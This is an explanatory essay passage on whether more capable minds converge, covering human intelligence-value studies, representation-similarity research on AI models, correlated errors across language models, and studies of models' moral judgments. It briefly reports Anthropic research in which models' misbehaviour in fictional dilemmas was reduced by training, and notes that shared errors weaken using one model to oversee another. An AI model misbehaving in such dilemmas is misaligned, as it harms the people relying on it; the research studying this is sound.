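Even a mind that had mastered everything would have to decide what to think about next. Two minds could both know all ten fields, yet one might spend its days composing music and the other proving theorems. The count of profiles doesn't capture this variety in interests. But the variety would come from the minds' tastes or circumstances, and we have no particular reason to expect it to increase with capacity.

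### From interests to values

Minds with any of the 252 profiles could share all their final values, just as the two doctors both want to reduce suffering. And the AI that wants digits of pi and the one that wants oak trees might both become experts on power stations. So we can infer little from test scores, careers and patents about whether larger minds would want different things.

Different interests could still lead to different values over time. Someone might begin studying gravestone lichens because a job was available, and after 20 years love them for their own sake. If minds often become attached to whatever they spend their time on, specialists will come to care about different things. This is the most plausible way to get from the argument's third step to variety in values, but it assumes that minds form attachments as humans do, instead of dropping a subject once it stops being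 useful.

Psychologists have measured how people's values vary with intelligence, but mostly by looking at averages. Onraet and colleagues (2015), in *The Association of Cognitive Ability with Right-wing Ideological Attitudes and Prejudice*, combined 67 studies with about 84,000 participants. People with higher cognitive ability were less likely to hold right-wing attitudes, with an average correlation of −0.20. Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting political beliefs with polygenic scores for cognitive performance and educational attainment*, studied more than 300 families and found that the more intelligent members of a family tended to be more socially liberal and less authoritarian. This makes it less likely that family background alone explains the link, though siblings also differ in their friends and schooling. *The negative intelligence-religiosity link may be differentiated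 according to cognitive test g-loadings* reports that more intelligent people also tend to be less religious, and that this link is stronger in studies with better measures of general intelligence.

These correlations might look like evidence of value convergence, since they suggest that abler people's views move in a common direction. But a correlation of −0.20 leaves plenty of room for disagreement. On the usual assumption that views are equally spread out at every level of ability, the spread among people of the same ability is

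√(1 − 0.20²) ≈ 0.98

times the spread in the whole population. So people who are equally intelligent would disagree about politics almost as much as people in general do. Attitudes can also depend on factual beliefs, and abler people differ from others in those as well, as they do about trade and markets.

When an average shifts, variety can either increase or decrease. The next table uses invented figures for two countries where more intelligent people are less religious.

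| | Religious people among the less able | Religious people among the abler | Chance that two less able people differ | Chance that two abler people differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devout country | 80% | 50% | 32% | 50% |
| Secular country | 40% | 10% | 48% | 18% |

In both countries, religion is 30 percentage points less common among more intelligent people. This makes them more varied in religion than less intelligent people in the devout country, but more alike in the secular one. We would therefore have to measure the spread of values directly to learn whether it is wider among more intelligent people.

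The closest test so far concerns personality, which influences what people care about but isn't the same thing. Some psychologists have proposed that more intelligent people differ more from one another in personality. *Using the 16PF to Test the Differentiation of Personality by Intelligence Hypothesis* (Schermer, Krammer and colleagues, 2020) tested this in 1,198 candidates for management jobs at a Canadian forestry company. The researchers split the candidates into a more intelligent half and a less intelligent half, then compared the spread of scores on 16 traits, such as warmth, dominance and self-reliance. None of the 16 differences in spread was statistically significant.

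Earlier results had been mixed. In one study, the more intelligent group varied more on most of the traits measured. Another found some evidence of this among adults but none among adolescents, and a third found greater variety in anxiety but not in the other four broad traits. The forestry candidates may have hidden some of their differences, because people who want a management job have good reason to describe themselves as calm and reliable. The forestry study compared the upper and lower halves of one group of applicants, so it couldn't rule out greater variety among people of exceptional ability.

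## Do AI models become more alike as they become more capable?

The applicants at the forestry company covered only part of the range of human ability. AI models cover a much wider range. Researchers can also study them in a way they can't study human experts, by putting identically worded questions to hundreds of models, scoring every answer and inspecting the calculations inside many of them.

But the models are far from independent. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and most share the same basic design. Developers also use existing models to label training data for new ones. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) expect this practice to grow. So two models that agree may be more like the pupils who shared a misprinted textbook than the astronomers who each calculated the eclipse. Values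 raise a further problem, because developers deliberately train their models to express some values and not others. Two chatbots may both condemn cruelty only because the companies that made them wanted them to.

### Comparing models from the inside

A model turns each picture or sentence it processes into a long list of numbers, called a representation. Inputs that the model treats as similar get similar lists. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They expected this even of models that learn from different kinds of data, such as pictures and text. Their main evidence was that the representations of more capable language models matched those of vision models more closely on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia.

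Researchers can't compare two models' lists number by number, because the lists may differ in length and the tenth number in one has nothing to do with the tenth in the other. They compare relations between inputs instead. One measure is neighbour overlap:

1. Take a picture of a tram, and find the ten other pictures whose representations in the vision model are closest to it.
2. Take the tram's caption, and find the ten closest captions in the language model.
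3. Count how many of those captions belong to the ten pictures, and divide by ten.
4. Repeat this for every picture, and take the average.

If the two models had nothing in common, the overlap would average 10/1,023, or about 0.01.

Another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole pattern of similarities at once. Let X and Y be tables of the two models' representations, with one row for each input and every column adjusted to average zero. Then

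CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 if the two patterns match exactly, whatever the scale or orientation of the representations, and 0 if the tables are uncorrelated.

### Similarity by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two ways these scores can rise without real convergence. One is that longer lists allow more accidental matches when the number of inputs is fixed, so the CKA of two unrelated models rises roughly in proportion to the lists' length. This barely affects neighbour overlap, because its chance level depends only on the numbers of neighbours and inputs.

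The number of layers can also raise similarity scores. A model processes its input in layers, each of which produces its own representation. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 20 layers each give 400 comparisons, and two with 80 layers each give 6,400. The highest of 6,400 scores will tend to be higher than the highest of 400, even if all the similarities are due to chance. More capable models tend to have longer lists of numbers and more layers, so both effects could be mistaken for convergence.

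Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the captions, so that pictures no longer went with their own captions, and finding the best match again. They repeated this many times and noted the score τ that only 5% of the shuffles exceeded. The calibrated score is

(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the observed score is below τ. Suppose a small model scores 0.50 and its threshold is 0.30, while a large model scores 0.60 and its threshold is 0.44. Both have a calibrated score of 0.29, so the large model's apparent advantage was due to chance.

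Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation between neighbour overlap and capability stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models' representations become more alike in which inputs are near neighbours, but not in how far apart those inputs are. The language models they used, from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, were several generations old by 2026.

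### What happens with more pictures

Even the agreement about neighbours may be less precise than it looks. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) increased the number of pictures from 1,024 to 15 million in *Back into Plato's Cave*, the overlap between one vision model's neighbours and one language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Among only 1,024 pictures, the ten closest to a photograph of a car may include anything with wheels. Among 15 million, a vision model might find a car in the same pose while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so their neighbours would differ even though both choices are sensible.

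Part of this fall was inevitable, since matching ten neighbours out of 15 million is much harder than matching ten out of 1,024. When Koepke and colleagues instead set the number of neighbours at 1% of the sample, the overlap held steady as the sample grew. But pairs of models trained on the same kind of data did much better on the ten-neighbour test, with overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62. Vision and language models therefore seem to agree about broad categories but organise the details differently. Longer captions for the language model helped only up to about 100 to 250 words.

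The link with capability also weakened. With a million pictures and ten neighbours, stronger language models no longer matched the vision model better than weaker ones did. Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models, including recent ones, on the original 1,024 pictures. The match levelled off among the recent models when they measured capability by tests of reasoning and general knowledge, but the old trend partly continued when they used tests of text prediction and everyday common sense.

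Language models, by contrast, can be almost identical to one another in this respect. Six models from different families ranked the similarities between captions within a category in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. But they had also learned from much of the same text. Agreement between a vision model and a language model is better evidence that models become alike because they learn about the same world, but that agreement turned out to be coarse.

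### Neighbours, links and distances

Two papers from autumn 2026 tried to reconcile these results. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) pointed out that earlier comparisons had mixed up two questions, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. They therefore devised a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, it joins all the inputs into one network using the shortest possible total length of links, then counts how many links the two networks share.

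After calibration, larger models shared more of these links, just as they shared more neighbours. You and colleagues then required the models to agree about distances as well, by giving each shared neighbour or link a weight of

exp(−|log(d₁/d₂)| / t)

where d₁ and d₂ are the distances in the two models, on a common scale, and a smaller t is stricter. If one model puts two inputs 10% further apart than the other does, their link counts for 0.91 when t is 1 and for 0.39 when t is 0.1. At the stricter of these settings, only 39% of the local agreement and 35% of the global agreement remained. The growth with capability also faded as the standard became stricter. On this account, models converge on which things are related to which, locally and globally, but much less on exact distances.

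*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argued that the conflicting studies used tests of different difficulty. Suppose three pictures lie at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from a fourth in one model, and at 1, 4 and 9 in another. The order of the pictures, and therefore the nearest neighbours, is the same in both models, but the distances differ. The pair can pass an easy test that compares neighbours and fail a harder one that compares distances, so two studies can report different results for the same pair and both be right.

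Shi and colleagues also weakened two earlier conclusions. About 88% of the links that the networks shared joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so the global agreement that You and colleagues reported was mostly local. Shi and colleagues also found that calibration can remove a real trend. The best match may occur in one pair of layers and the highest chance scores in another, so calibration subtracts a chance score that doesn't apply to the best match. For the LLaMA-1 family, it turned a positive trend with size (0.68) into a negative one (−0.85). When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or the end of each model, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its original direction. It is therefore still unclear whether representations converge globally.

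### From representations to answers

Models with perfectly matching representations could still hold different beliefs, because they can use those representations in different ways. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, studied 16 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They divided each model's layers at the first point where its representations could be used to predict, better than chance, whether it would answer correctly. The average similarity between models, measured by CKA, was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. The models took in the problems in similar ways but worked towards their answers differently.

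Usama and Chang found that models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (average CKA 0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). This is the opposite of what one might expect if models were alike because they had learned to represent the same reality. Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed have to use similar methods, but they offer this only as a guess made after seeing the results.

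Usama and Chang did not calibrate their similarity scores, and 800 problems is a small sample for representations thousands of numbers long, so the scores need the caution that Gröger and colleagues recommend. Models with random weights, which had learned nothing, scored 0.864 with one another, while the trained models scored 0.612. Much of the similarity must therefore come from how engineers build these models or from the measure itself.

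### Models that make the same mistakes

Researchers can avoid these difficulties by looking only at the models' answers. We would expect accurate models to agree on right answers, so their shared errors are more revealing. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 349 models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second dataset, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, the figure was 60%, compared with 33% by chance.

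So the simple formula for agreement between independent minds does not hold for these models. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more mistakes, but more accurate models also shared more mistakes after allowing for this. In the second dataset, Kim and colleagues' results imply that two models of average accuracy from different companies would give the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both got wrong, rising to about 74% if each model were one standard deviation more accurate. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

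Goel and colleagues also found that mistakes become more alike as capability rises, using a measure that corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would reach. The measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

Neither result proves that the models' ways of thinking are converging. As models improve, misleading questions make up a growing share of the ones they still get wrong. Suppose a test has 100 questions, each with three wrong options. On 10 of them, one wrong option is so tempting that every model chooses it, while the models answer the other 90 independently of one another.

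| | Right on ordinary questions | Both wrong | Both wrong with the same answer | Share of joint mistakes that match | Similarity corrected for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weaker models | 50% | 32.5 | 17.5 | 54% | 0.14 |
| Two stronger models | 90% | 10.9 | 10.3 | 94% | 0.49 |

Both measures rise steeply, even though the stronger models are just as independent of one another on ordinary questions as the weaker ones and just as easily misled by the other questions. The only difference is that the stronger models no longer make the mistakes that used to vary from model to model. This is still a kind of convergence, and it matters to anyone who relies on one model to check another, but it can happen without the models sharing any new errors.

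When models fail the same questions, this can tell us more about the test than about the models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. But some of the hardest questions were about a document the models had not been given, and one was about a court ruling too recent for them to have learned about. Another included the option "thirty percent (10%)".

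However, most mistakes were on questions that some models got right. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote among all 15 was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Voting would have worked much better if the models had made different mistakes.

Manrique and colleagues also found that models resembled others of similar ability more than others from the same company. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of this similarity follows from accuracy alone, since two models that both answer a question correctly give the same answer. Two independent models as accurate as Opus and Gemini would agree on about 79% of the questions, while two as accurate as the weakest models in the study would agree on about 40%.

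Choosing models from different families removes only some of the shared error. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, gave 15 models pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. They trained simple classifiers to read from each model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. If two models wrongly accept a share p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share that both accept is

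p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

With one type of classifier, the average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, these correlations imply that two models from the same family would both accept 9.8% of false claims, and two from different families would both accept 8.2%. If the models were independent, the figure would be 4%. In the actual data, the share was 9.8% for the same family and 8.9% for different families. With another type of classifier, it was no lower for different families.

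### Two refutations of one hypothesis

Models can also agree because they have each found the right answer. In October 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for a list of variables satisfies a set of conditions, each involving three variables. The hypothesis said, roughly, that the time any method needs doubles whenever the number of variables grows by some fixed amount. Both companies' models found methods whose running time grows more slowly.

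OpenAI released its refutation on 26 October. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal version of its model Claude had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, so it could not have copied OpenAI's published proof. The two systems were not fully independent, because both companies' models learn from published mathematics and computer science. But much of that work assumed the hypothesis was true, so imitating it would have led both systems to the wrong conclusion. In this respect they were more like the astronomers than the pupils.

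The result probably differs from the multiple-choice tests because proofs can be checked. A model can test each step as it works on a proof, and a computer verified OpenAI's finished proof line by line. A model that recalls only part of a Colombian statute and has no access to the text can't check its answer this way. Similarly, human experts agree more where they get clear feedback. But we can't tell from one shared discovery how often capable models reach the truth separately, especially since we hear about such cases because they succeeded.

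### Do models' values become more alike?

The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, not just the few that companies have chosen to build, so it could be true even if today's models have similar values. Such similarity could still be evidence about which values capable minds are likely to have, but studies of this question seem to contradict one another.

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and reported in *Utility Engineering* (2025) that the models' preferences became more alike as capability rose. Kirgis's *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) appeared to find the reverse. Kirgis asked 21 models from six companies to rate how wrong 116 acts were on a scale from 0 to 4. The acts included copying a classmate's exam answers, joking with competitors about one's own employer's bad year, and taking the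 family car against a father's orders. Each act violates a value such as fairness, loyalty or respect for authority, and a representative sample of Americans had already rated them all.

Most of the models judged harm, unfairness and restrictions on liberty more harshly than the Americans did, and disloyalty, disobedience and impurity less harshly. Models from the same company tended to resemble one another. For almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average. Kirgis concludes that models differ more from people and from one another as they become more capable.

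But Kirgis reports a trend in the distance between models and people, not in the distance between one model and another. Suppose the average American is at 0 on a line, two older models are at 1 and 2, and their successors are at 4 and 4.5. The new models are further from the average American but closer to each other. Kirgis found that the more capable models had mostly moved in the same direction, towards care, fairness and liberty and away from loyalty and authority. So the results are compatible with the claim in *Utility Engineering*, but they don't establish it.

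Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, found that larger models were closer to people. Takemoto used dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should save when it can't save everyone. For each of 75 model configurations, he estimated how strongly nine factors affected its choices, such as whether the people were young or old and whether they were crossing the road legally. He then measured the distance D between these nine numbers and the human averages. If S is the size of the model, the distance followed

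D ∝ S^(−0.10)

so a model ten times as large was about 21% closer to people, and one a thousand times as large was about half as far away. Size accounted for about half of the variation.

| Study | What the models did | What the researchers compared | As models became larger or more capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Chose between outcomes | Models with one another | Preferences became more alike |
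| Kirgis | Rated how wrong 116 acts were | Models with Americans | Models moved further away, mostly in one direction |
| Takemoto | Chose whom a car should save | Models with people in many countries | Models moved closer |

Takemoto's result limits how far apart large models can be. Two models that are each within a distance D of the human average can't be more than 2D from each other, so the largest possible gap between them shrinks as D shrinks. They could still differ within that limit, because two models can be equally far from the average in opposite directions. Takemoto also observed that larger models varied less in their distance from people, but he left open whether they share one set of values or respond more consistently.

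### Why the studies disagree

One study found models moving away from people and another found them moving closer, partly because the studies used different tasks, human samples and models. A model could agree with most of the world that a car should save more lives rather than fewer, yet differ from the average American about disloyal employees. Kirgis tested well-known commercial and open models, while Takemoto included some that were thousands of times smaller than the largest. Some of the improvement Takemoto found may come from including very small models that could barely follow the dilemmas.

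Inconsistent answers are another possible explanation. If a model's answers vary at random from one occasion to the next, its values will look less like those of other models than they really are. Statisticians often describe this effect with the formula

measured correlation = true correlation × √(r₁r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two models, that is, how closely each model's answers on one occasion match its own answers on another. Suppose the true correlation between two models' preferences is always 0.8. If both models have a reliability of 0.5, the measured correlation will be 0.4. If better models have a reliability of 0.9, it will be 0.72. Preferences would seem to converge with capability even though the models had only become steadier.

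Kirgis warns that language models are also extremely sensitive to the wording of questions, and cites a 2024 study by Nunes and colleagues, who found that models gave inconsistent answers to two questionnaires based on the same theory of morality. If a small change in wording can alter what a model seems to value, two models may appear to agree because they react to the wording in the same way.

Some results are more robust. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave models from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek 5,728 real dilemmas that people had posted on Reddit, such as whether to move to a city or stay in a small town. About 92.5% of the choices stayed the same when the order of the two options was reversed. All three models tended to favour personal growth and exploration over kindness and connection to others, whether the advice was about careers,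 friendship or relationships.

However, changing the order of the options is a mild test, and it doesn't show what would happen if someone reworded the dilemma. The study also doesn't rank the models by capability, so it can't show whether the shared preference grows stronger as models improve. The preference may come from the text the models learned from or from how their developers trained them. For example, a company that wants an encouraging chatbot might well end up with one that tells people to take the job in the city.

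### How far do trained values carry over?

If developers can give models values that last, similar values among models may reflect similar decisions by their developers. In *Teaching Claude Why*, a 2026 Anthropic study, Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This reduced the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on a test that put them in fictional dilemmas. The models also improved when trained on stories about AI systems behaving well and on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which explains how the company wants Claude to act and why. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved scores on it but not the results of separate audits.

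So some training in values carries over to quite different situations, and the choice of training material makes a large difference. But Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

This makes surveys of models' values harder to interpret. Two models might give the same answers about students who cheat because their developers trained them on similar questions, yet behave differently when working for days on a task they weren't prepared for. Studies of existing models cannot easily separate the effect of capability from that of training, because the companies that build the most capable models also work hardest on how those models behave. A better test would train equally capable models towards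 different values and check whether the differences persist as the models become more capable.
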